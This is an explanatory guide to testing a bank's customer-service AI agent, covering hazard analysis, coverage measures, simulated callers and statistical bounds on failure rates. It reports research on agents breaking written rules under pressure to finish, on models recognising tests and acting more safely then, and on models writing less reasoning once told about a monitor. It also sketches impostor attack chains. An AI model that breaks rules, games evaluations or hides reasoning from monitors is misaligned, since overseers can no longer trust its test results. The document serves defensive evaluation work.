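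System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands instead. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, sets out the method:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a customer losing money to a thief.
2. Name the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that could lead to those losses. The handbook suggests no more than about seven to ten.
3. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets.
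4. For each command, work out when it would lead to a hazard.
5. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

In the fourth step, the analyst considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The bank's agent might fail to freeze a card that a customer reports stolen. It might freeze the wrong customer's card. It might freeze the right card too late, after a long series of questions. Or it might leave a freeze in place after the fraud team has cleared the alert. A list of tool calls would not show the first of these failures, because the agent never makes the call.

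The analyst must also state the context, since few commands are always unsafe. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes are needed on landing but dangerous during a normal takeoff. Thomas's 2012 procedure uses one table for the contexts in which giving a command is hazardous and another for those in which withholding it is. Many of the entries come from the states in the inventory. The analyst includes unsafe commands even when safeguards already exist, because STPA assumes the worst case.

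*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, although no tool has failed and nobody has attacked the system. To anticipate this, an analyst lists everyone affected, including people who never use the agent, and what each of them values. The analyst then turns each value into a possible loss, looks for behaviour that could cause it, and writes rules on data flows and the order of calls. One rule for the calendar agent forbids emails containing details that should be kept private from the recipient.

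With rules this precise, a computer can check sequences exhaustively. The researchers built a simplified mathematical model of the tools and used a program to examine every possible run up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the rules still allowed useful runs. The result applies to the model rather than to a working agent, and it depends on private data being labeled correctly. But it suggests that a team could check every short sequence of tool calls for a narrow agent, even though it could never check every conversation.

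At the bank, the analyst would consider the account holder who is not on the call. The account holder values her privacy, and loses it if the agent looks up her account and then answers questions from someone who has not passed the identity check. In the 96 classes, that sequence had been hidden in the group that seemed harmless.

STPA takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines tools that use language models to do part of it and finds new hazards in the tools, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis. STPA also depends on people thinking of the right losses, so it can't replace the inventory. A team that never thought about identity theft might still notice in the inventory that the contact-details tool accepts a date of birth, and ask why.

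### The enumeration problem

In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute argue that conventional risk assessment does not work for general-purpose agents. An organisation normally lists the full scope of each new activity and assesses it before deployment. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, and the agent may respond differently to the same request. Risk assessors won't approve what they cannot characterise, so many of these agents never get beyond experiments, according to the report.

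The argument applies only partly to the invented bank. Whatever callers say, the agent can call only five tools, and each tool's code limits what it can change. The bank can therefore list the possible direct effects on its records, but not the conversations that lead to them. An agent that can run any code has no such limit. An agent that finds new tools as it works has no such limit either, and the set of actions it can take may grow after the assessor has signed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finding tools this way as increasingly common.

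Conventional assessment may also not require a list of every activity. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) summarises the stages of ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. In that summary, the identification stage addresses the question "What could happen?" and produces a set of salient failure modes. An assessor could draw up such a set for a broad agent without listing all its activities, but would have less reason to think the set complete.

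### Narrowing the permissions

Reid and colleagues write that the usual response is to shrink the set of actions the system can take until a conventional assessment fits. They think this can work well for large numbers of routine decisions, but that it confines agents to narrow, procedural tasks.

Suppose the bank removes the contact-details tool and sends those requests to staff. The number of possible sequences of one to six tool calls falls from 19,530 to 5,460. More importantly, the agent can no longer redirect anyone's security codes, however persuasive the caller. But customers who have moved house will have to wait for a member of staff.

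A milder option is to restrict the order of calls. The bank's code could refuse to unfreeze a card for 24 hours after a change of phone number. That would block the impostor who changed a supposed father's number and then asked to unfreeze his card, and the agent would keep both tools. However, a genuine customer with a frozen card who had just changed their number would also have to wait up to 24 hours.

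Either restriction has to be enforced in code. Yang and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection once tools began to fail.

The market is moving towards broader tools. Stein examined 177,436 public tools and estimated from downloads that tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those for controlling a browser or computer, drove the increase. Downloads do not show whether an agent called a tool, and most of the tools were for software development, so the trend in banking may differ. Still, an organisation that requires a closed list of actions will probably have to turn down some products that its competitors use.

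### Approving plans instead of the agent

Reid and colleagues also suggest that an organisation might approve an agent's plans rather than the agent itself. *Agentao* has a mode that could support this by letting the agent read and plan while the harness blocks changes to files, memory and tasks. A reviewer would then see a short list of proposed calls instead of having to imagine every call the agent could make.

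The reviewers' workload depends on how many plans a person has to check. At 30 seconds per plan, reviewing one plan for each of the bank's 200,000 monthly conversations would take about 1,667 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 11 people. If reviewers saw only plans that change contact details, and there were 4,000 of those a month, they would need about 33 hours. They may also review more carefully with fewer plans, since Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests for confirmation stop paying attention to them.

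The agent may depart from its plan after the first step, because each tool's result affects what the model does next. After a failed call, it might switch to a more powerful tool that the reviewer never saw, as often happened in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The harness would have to block every call outside the approved plan and send a revised plan back for approval.

A bank that has people approve the system's plans still needs an inventory of the actions the system could take. A plan to "update the customer's record" looks harmless to a reviewer who does not know that the tool can change a date of birth. The bank also has to know which tool calls could hurt someone to decide which plans a person should see. Plan approval is most useful as an extra control on a few dangerous classes of action the bank has already identified.

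### A requirement that someone could meet

"The full range of actions" cannot mean every possible conversation. If it means only the actions in the agent's instructions, the requirement would miss the kind of hidden ability that destroyed PocketOS's database. A workable version would require four things:

- The inventory lists every tool, credential and data source in the deployed system, with what each one accepts when a tester tries it.
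- Every call that the software accepts belongs to a class, as does every sequence of calls up to a stated length.
- The team has traced each hazard on an agreed list back to the calls, or missing calls, that could cause it.
- Code blocks any call outside the classes, and the inventory states which classes the tests will leave out and why.

An independent reviewer could prove such an inventory incomplete by finding one call that the system accepts but that belongs to no class. At the bank, a change to the date of birth would have been enough. The classes also allow coverage to be measured as the share of classes tested. If the bank has 120 classes after splitting some of the original 96, its head of customer service can see that the tests reached 110 of them and ask about the other ten.

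An agent that can browse the whole web or run any code will not meet this requirement unless its operator confines it, for example to approved sites and an isolated machine that holds no credentials beyond those it needs. An organisation that leaves such an agent unconfined can still test it against known hazards, but cannot claim to have tested the agent's full range of actions.

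## Designing tests that reach the limits

Even with a complete action inventory, a tester has to choose which tool calls and conversations to try. The methods below find different faults and are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Why nobody can test everything

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells government test teams that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Testers have never tried every state of a large system. They describe the conditions in which it will operate, test some points within those conditions, and infer what happens between and beyond them. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound.

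No comparable theory exists for machine-learning models. A small change in the input can produce a very different output, so passing two tests is weak evidence that the model would pass a test between them. If developers retrain the model, the results describe a version that is no longer in use.

The Department does not apply this argument to programs that follow human-written rules, because ordinary software testing works for those. In the bank's agent, the refund tool is such a program, but the language model that controls when the tool runs is not. The guidebook's first edition leaves most of the detail on generative AI to later editions, but its reasoning fits a customer-service agent well.

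### One test for each class

The tester starts with one test for each class of actions in the inventory. For the class in which a verified bank customer freezes her own card, the test might be a short call from someone who has lost her purse. These tests quickly reveal large faults, such as a tool that nobody connected.

Getting an agent to take a particular action can be hard. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) studied ten systems, most of which had several agents working together. They used the source code to map which tools each agent was allowed or forbidden to use, and which agents could hand work to others. A program then wrote requests meant to trigger each link, with a limited number of retries, but triggered only 54 of the 75 permitted links between agents and tools and 36 of the 48 handovers. A tester with one test per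 class should check the logs to confirm that each test triggered the intended call.

Forbidden actions need more care to test. If the agent never unfreezes a card that the fraud team froze, it may be because no caller asked it to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a prohibition as tested only when the log contains explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt.

This method uses one example to represent a whole class, which is fairly safe for the refund tool's code but risky for the model. If one caller says her card was stolen and another says hers was "nicked", the agent might freeze only the first card. The tester should therefore write several versions of each request.

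When a test has many versions, someone has to decide which responses are correct, and several replies may be acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this the test oracle problem. One partial answer is metamorphic testing, which compares runs that ought to agree. For example, two callers with the same complaint but different names should get the same refund. The comparison would miss an error that affected both callers equally, such as paying each £50 that the bank did not owe.

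### Values on either side of a limit

Programmers often make mistakes at limits, so the next tests go there. Three single refunds check different parts of the refund tool's £500 daily limit:

| Refund | Correct result | Fault the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| £499.99 | Pay | The limit is too low |
| £500.00 | Pay | The programmer wrote "under £500" instead of "up to £500" |
| £500.01 | Refuse | The limit is too high, or the code has none |

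The tool could pass all three tests and still break the daily limit if its code compares each refund with £500 but never adds up the day's total. A customer who receives £300 in the morning and £300 in the afternoon would get £600, although neither refund exceeds the limit alone. To find this fault, the tester has to make the second call without resetting the account after the first.

In a harder version, both requests arrive at the same moment, one by phone and one by chat. If both copies of the agent read the day's total before either has recorded its payment, both will see £0 and pay.

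The tester should send these values directly to the refund tool as well as asking for them in conversation, because the agent's refusal does not show whether the code would have stopped the payment.

Some limits can't be expressed as numbers. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) recommends considering "boundary" or "tail-end" scenarios because a model may have been trained on few examples of them and may not give sensible results. At the bank, these might include a call from someone with power of attorney, or from a widow asking about her late husband's account.

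Boundary tests are much less effective at finding the model's own errors. According to the Department of Defense, a learned model's failures may be scattered throughout its range instead of at the edges. The agent might handle every request near £500 correctly, then refund £42.17 that the caller isn't owed because of how they described a late parcel.

### Combinations of conditions

Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose the tester picks five conditions and gives each one four values:

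| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Caller | Account holder; joint holder; holder of a power of attorney; stranger |
| Identity check | Passed; failed; abandoned halfway; never started |
| Card | Active; frozen by the customer; frozen by the fraud team; reported stolen |
| Last change of phone number | Over a year ago; last month; yesterday; during this call |
| Refunds already paid today | £0; £200; £499.99; £500 |

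Five conditions with four values each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. *Pairwise testing* uses a much smaller set, called a covering array, in which every pair of values from two different conditions appears at least once. Testers can generate one with tools such as ACTS and PICT, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists among the main options.

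Here, 16 tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any two conditions. The five conditions form 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. Each test sets all five conditions at once, so it covers 10 combinations. Covering all 160 therefore takes at least 160 ÷ 10 = 16 tests, and in this case a set of exactly 16 exists.

Using only 16 tests leaves most combinations of three or more values untested. There are 10 ways to choose three of the five conditions, and each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of values, or 640 in total. The 16 tests cover 160 of these, or 25%. If a fault occurs only with one of the 640 combinations, and all are equally likely, the tests have a 75% chance of missing it.

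Such a fault could be serious. For example, an impostor might pass the identity check with stolen details and change the phone number. If the agent then sends a security code to the new number, the impostor can read it back. The agent might treat the code as fresh proof of identity and unfreeze a card that the fraud team had frozen. This would not happen if the caller had failed the identity check, the number were a year old, or the customer had frozen the card herself. A larger set of 64 tests could cover every combination of three values, including this one.

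Testers may also be tempted to stop before covering every pair. *SeqTG* (2026) reports an experiment in which two standard tools, PICT and Jenny, used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10% of pairs on 100 randomly generated problems. Stopping at 90% would save a lot of work, but it could miss dangerous combinations because the tools choose pairs for efficiency, not by potential harm. The bank should list its most dangerous combinations by hand and set the tool to include them.

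### Conversations with simulated customers

A covering array does not cover how a call develops. A caller may change her story after a refusal, or the agent may repeat a payment because the first attempt seemed to fail. Testers explore these cases with a simulated customer, usually a second language model given a goal and some background facts. The simulated customer sees only what the agent tells it and replies based on that.

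In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems this way on 555 tasks from nine areas of business. Before each task, their software restored a set of invented customer records. Afterwards it checked the agent's tool calls, their values and order, its replies, the final records, and whether the agent had done anything forbidden, skipping any checks that didn't matter for the task. A run succeeded only if it passed every check for its task. Success rates in the main test ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56.4%.

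One run shows why the checks have to be used together. An agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was correct, and it passed the checks on which tools it had called and in what order. The mistake appeared only in the customer's loyalty account, which held 310 points instead of 155.

Testers can also make tools fail mid-call, a technique called fault injection. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* recommends it as a test of reliability. A useful test for the bank would make the refund tool pay a customer and then return an error, to see whether the agent pays her again.

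Simulated customers also make mistakes. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents for a utility company, simulated callers sometimes skipped a request or hung up while waiting. The completion rate rose from 27.2% to 29.1% after the researchers removed 305 calls for such reasons and another 97 because of wrong verdicts or lost sessions. Clearer instructions can reduce these mistakes. *BizAgentBench* (2026) reports that a simulated customer broke the rules of the exercise in 4 of 50 tasks, and in none after the researchers clarified its instructions.

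These mistakes can also make an agent look safer than it is. If a simulated impostor hangs up before asking the agent to unfreeze the card, the card stays frozen, and poorly designed scoring software may record a pass. The tester should count a safety test only if the caller made the dangerous request.

Simulation has made large test sets affordable. Running the agent through all 555 tasks cost Banerjee and colleagues an estimated $2.14 to $191, depending on the commercial model. At those prices, the bank could test all 1,024 combinations for about $4 to $350, plus the cost of the simulated customer and the grading. But someone still has to decide what the agent should do in each case. At five minutes per case, that would take about 85 hours for all the combinations, compared with 80 minutes for the 16 pairwise tests.

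Testing every combination becomes expensive as conditions are added. Ten conditions with four values each have 1,048,576 combinations, and running each one once would cost about $4,000 to $360,000 at the same prices.

### How often agents break rules in tests

In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, 165 of the 555 tasks included something the agent must not do or change. The 16 systems broke at least one of these prohibitions in 8.8% of their 2,640 runs on those tasks and passed every check in 66.8%. In most of the failed runs, the agent respected the prohibitions but got something else wrong. The bank should report the two kinds of failure separately, since a customer who has to ring back is usually better off than one whose account the agent gave to a stranger.

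Whether an agent follows a rule can depend more on where the rule is written than on whether the agent has read it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. In one version the user stated the rule in the request, and in another it appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to. The researchers also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the agent had instructions to complete the job, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

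| Where the rule was | Runs that broke it, without pressure | Runs that broke it, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of cases where agents broke a document rule under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of those runs, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often broke rules by using an emergency option meant for other situations.

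These percentages are not forecasts for a live service, because in every task with a rule, the rule conflicted with the goal and the agent had nobody to ask. The bank's agent, by contrast, could pass a caller to staff. The results also depended heavily on the model. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%.

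If the live agent will look up the refund policy in a staff manual, the tester should leave the policy there, because copying it into the test request would probably make the agent follow it more often in the test than it will in use. The test should also include any standing instruction to keep going until the customer's problem is solved. That instruction may itself cause violations, since half of the extra violations under pressure in these results happened before the software first sent the agent back to work.

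Agents are also less consistent than their average scores suggest. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, averaged an 85.5% success rate over three rounds but completed only 78.2% of the tasks in all three. It passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but the results of 30 tasks changed between those rounds.

Overall scores can stay steady across repeated tests while individual results change. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated 100 complaints five times each with three models and found little variation in overall scores, but this doesn't show that the agents handled each complaint consistently. A bank's stable average does not help a customer if the agent protects her account on Monday and gives someone else access to it on Tuesday.

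### Automated search for failures

The tests so far follow a plan made in advance. In *search-based testing*, a program uses the result of each test to choose the next. For the bank, it might score a conversation 0 if the agent refuses to discuss a card frozen by the fraud team, 1 if it looks up the card, 2 if it offers to unfreeze it, and 3 if it tries to unfreeze it. The program keeps the highest-scoring conversations, varies them, runs the new versions and repeats the process.

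The Department of Defense suggests using search methods to find a system's worst behaviour, because conventional test plans can miss failures that lie between the planned test points. The search needs a realistic simulation, because it may run thousands of attempts that nobody would allow on real accounts.

Automatically written tests find real faults. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's program tried to get agents to use forbidden tools, and it produced violations of 23 of the 248 restrictions. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes tests for an agent's harness. It found 122 faults, 88 of them previously unknown, in current versions of widely used agents. In a trial on 250 past faults, it caught 43 and missed 207, while the best general-purpose program caught 2.

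A search finds only the kinds of failure that its scoring covers. The bank's program would find conversations in which the agent unfroze a card, but miss one in which it read out a customer's address. The number of failures it finds is also a poor guide to how often customers will encounter them, because the program deliberately tries to cause failures. Twelve successful attempts might all exploit the same weakness, which real callers would almost never hit, or which fraudsters would find within a week.

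### Human red-teaming

In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make the system do harm, usually on a copy with invented accounts. The bank might invite fraud investigators and experienced call-centre staff, who know how impostors behave and can change their approach when something surprising happens.

These testers are most useful for finding harms that nobody has listed. For example, one might play a customer's violent former partner, who knows her date of birth, her mother's maiden name and her old address. He uses these details to pass the identity check as her, then asks the agent to confirm her new address. If the agent reads it out, it puts the customer in danger even though it has followed every rule.

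A red team's results depend heavily on who is in it and how much time they have. A week without findings could mean that the system is robust or that the team ran out of ideas. Red-teaming is therefore a poor way to compare two systems unless the same people spend similar time on each. When the team finds a failure, it should turn it into a scripted test to repeat on later versions.

### What coverage scores measure

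A coverage score depends on which list the tester measures against. Huo and colleagues write that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Teams choose their own measures, and some use measures made for ordinary software.

*Line coverage* is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. *Branch coverage* is the share of its possible choices that the tests take. Suppose the refund tool contains one rule, which refuses refunds of more than £500 and pays all others. Tests at £100 and £600 run every line and take both branches, so both scores are 100%. But they would also pass if the programmer had mistakenly written "£500 or more".

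A *mutation score* measures this weakness. A tool plants small faults in the code, such as changing "more than £500" to "£500 or more", and calculates the share that make at least one test fail. A test at exactly £500 would catch that fault. None of the three measures would reveal that the programmer forgot the daily total, because the missing code can't be run or altered.

Xiong and colleagues calculated these measures for the code that depends on the model's output in ten open-source agent systems, using the tests that came with each system. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines and caught 34% of the planted faults. The best-tested system, Kimi Code, had 93% line coverage, but its tests missed 29% of the planted faults.

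These measures apply to the software around the model. Researchers have also tried counting how many of a neural network's units the tests activate, but *RACC* (2026) describes the established versions as impractical for large language models because of the computation involved. Testers of agents therefore mostly count features of the agent's behaviour and rules:

| Measure | What it counts | Harm that a score of 100% could hide at the bank |
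|---|---|---|
| Class coverage | Classes of action with at least one test | The agent ignores a stolen card because of the caller's wording |
| Boundary coverage | Limits tested at and on either side | The agent makes a small refund that nobody is owed |
| Pairwise coverage | Pairs of values that appear in some test | An impostor exploits a combination of three conditions |
| Tool coverage | Permitted and forbidden tools tested for each agent | The agent uses the right tool on the wrong account |
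| Policy-violation coverage | Written rules that a test invites the agent to break | The agent does something harmful that no rule forbids |
| Hazard coverage | Listed hazards with at least one scenario | A customer suffers a harm that nobody listed |

A high score on any of these coverage measures can come with a low pass rate. *Skill Coverage* (2026), for example, counts a rule as covered whether the agent obeyed it or broke it.

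Even well-known tests can have low coverage. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured what share of a company's rules a set of tasks challenges. In their experiments, a rule counted as covered if at least three tasks involved a request that would break it. They used language models as judges and applied the measure to the airline tasks in *τ³-bench*, a successor to *τ-bench*. Coverage was 31% according to one judge and 46% according to another. An agent could get a perfect score on those tasks even though they barely test it on most of the airline's rules.

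Suppose the invented bank scores 100% on the first five measures in the table, so its tests reach all 120 classes, every limit, all 160 pairs, every tool and every written rule. The former partner could still get the customer's new address, because the lists don't distinguish the customer from someone else who passes the identity check. The tester would write a test for this case only if someone had listed "a dangerous person learns where a customer lives" as a hazard.

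*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes writing test scenarios from a register of an agent's risks, which would help test for a hazard if it were in the register. It also proposes combining the results into a "Risk Coverage Score". A single number makes agents easy to compare, but good results on many minor risks can outweigh a bad result on a serious one.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes the safer approach of keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the tests begin. The bank should also list what it did not test. Otherwise, the head of customer service could see a score of 99% without knowing that nobody has tested whether the agent will unfreeze a card just after changing the phone number.

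## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the invented bank's testers run 3,000 simulated calls and find no failures. The head of customer service can't conclude from this that the agent never fails. The one-in-10,000 fault from the earlier example has about a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 calls, in which case it could surface only after the agent is live. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect language models generally to show failures in use that testing missed, because people use them far more often than developers can test them. Testers can't show that the failure rate is zero, but they can calculate how high it might be.

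### Calculating the upper bound

Assume that every run has the same probability of failing, *p*, and that the result of one run has no effect on another. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean set becomes. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean set would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

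(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For most purposes, it is accurate enough to approximate the upper bound as 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 200,000 conversations |
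|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 5,900 |
| 300 | 1 in 101 | 1,990 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 200 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

Even after the 3,000 clean runs, there could still be about 200 failures a month. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the bank needs 29,956 clean runs, and even then there could be about 20 failures a month. At the prices in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, that many runs would cost roughly $115 to $10,300, not counting the cost of the simulated customer and the grading. The test in the last row of the table would take as many calls as the bank receives in six weeks.

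The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a set of tests would come back clean less than 5% of the time. At that confidence level, 200 failures a month is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, because calculating that would require assuming how likely each rate was before the tests. A bank that wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 in the rule with 4.6, which raises the bound from 200 failures a month to about 310.

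A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 320 failures a month. Once the engineers fix the fault, the new version needs its own 3,000 runs, because the other 2,999 results came from the old version. The engineers will probably rerun only the test that failed and be tempted to report a clean set.

Repeating the whole set after each fix can also produce a clean result by luck. If the fixes achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000, each new set still has about a 5% chance of coming out clean. After 14 attempts, the team is more likely than not to have had at least one clean set. The team should therefore report every set it ran, including those that failed.

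### Runs that repeat one another

The formula assumes independent runs, and testers can easily break that assumption by reusing scripts. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scripts repeated 100 times each, and the agent either always fails a given script or never does. The 3,000 runs then provide only as much information as 30 independent runs, so the upper bound is 9.5%, or about 19,000 failures a month instead of 200.

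Most agents fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for similar cases, which here means dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per script and *ρ* measures how alike the results of one script are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different scripts) to 1 (identical). With 100 runs per script and *ρ* at 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275, so the agent could still fail up to about 2,200 times a month. The bank cannot estimate *ρ* from a clean set, because all the results are the same. It can avoid the problem by writing 3,000 different scripts and running each once.

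Running each request only once also limits what a test can show. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always producing its most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request with the usual randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
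|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Rewording a request, even with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A thousand clean repeats of one wording therefore prove little about another. The bank needs a large set of different calls to estimate the overall rate of harmful answers, and separate repeats of the few requests where one failure would be serious.

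The testing software can also make results depend on one another. Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses. If the bank uses the same language model for the agent, the simulated customer and the grader, all three may miss the same kind of fraud in every run.

### Tests unlike real use

An upper bound applies only to the mix of calls that the testers ran. If the bank spreads 3,000 runs evenly over its 120 classes of action, each class gets 25. Twenty-five clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 11% in that class. If 400 callers a month ask about a card that the fraud team froze, the agent could wrongly unfreeze 45 of those cards without contradicting the test results.

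An even spread also gives a poor estimate of the overall rate, because real calls aren't spread evenly across the classes. To estimate that rate, the bank should draw calls at random from real traffic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each, has the new model write a replacement, and grades the result. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, after removing identifying details. Its estimates typically differed from the real rate by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were more than ten times that.

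*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports mixed results. The researchers compared methods in 13 cases, across several GPT-5 releases, where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases, while prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in 7. But for GPT-5.4, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replays were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. In the worst prediction for GPT-5.4, the researchers expected the model to pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times in 100,000 turns, but it did so 35.2 times.

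Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers used a second language model to simulate the tools. After they gave it the original files and a record of past tool calls, another model could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones.

The bank could replay recorded calls between customers and staff, which would be a better basis for estimating the overall failure rate than scripts that testers invent. But customers may talk differently to a machine. OpenAI's method also regenerates only one answer, so it would miss a fault that builds up over a long call, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

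### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this in models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI reported the finding in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the figure is from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on that work.

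Other tests have produced lower figures. Anthropic reported that its earlier Mythos model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The tests differed, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models. A low figure may also mean only that a model writes down less of its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when instructed to, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less once they were told about a monitor.

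A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. If that held for the bank's agent, its test results would make it look safer than it is.

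An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found an error in the opposite direction. All six models it compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and giving it a false purpose changed them the other way.

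These findings fit together if the model's behavior depends more on what a test appears to be for than on whether it is being tested. The agent may be careful with a simulated impostor whose story is obviously suspicious, but respond helpfully to a real one, who will try to sound like any other customer.

For the bank, this weakens a pass by an unknown amount. Suppose its agent considered that it might be in a test in 96% of the 3,000 runs, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did in AISI's test. The agent would have shown no sign of this in only 120 runs, and 120 clean runs are consistent with up to about 4,900 failures a month. That figure is probably too pessimistic, since a model may notice a test and still behave as usual. But more runs of the same kind would not resolve the uncertainty, because they would only measure more precisely how the agent behaves in that test.

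More realistic tests would help. OpenAI reports that when it asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as tests, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost all of those from traditional tests. The bank's testers could run a similar check on their simulated calls. They could also repeat some calls with the test's purpose stated in the prompt to see whether the agent acts differently.

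### Mistakes by the grader

The *grader* is the person or program that decides whether each run passed. If the grader misses some failures, a test set with no recorded failures may still contain some. If the bank's grader catches 80% of failures, the upper bound has to be divided by 0.8, which raises the 200 possible failures a month to 250. If it catches only half, the 200 becomes 400.

Testers can estimate the share of failures the grader misses by planting known failures in, say, 100 transcripts and counting how many it catches. Even if it catches all 100, it could still miss up to about 3% of similar failures (the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three). It may miss a larger share of the kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

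Language models are cheap graders, but El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the results reflect the grading model's biases and weaknesses. They also warn that an apparent failure may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software. Where possible, the bank should use ordinary code to check which records the agent changed, and use the language model only for what code can't judge, such as whether a reply gave away someone's address.

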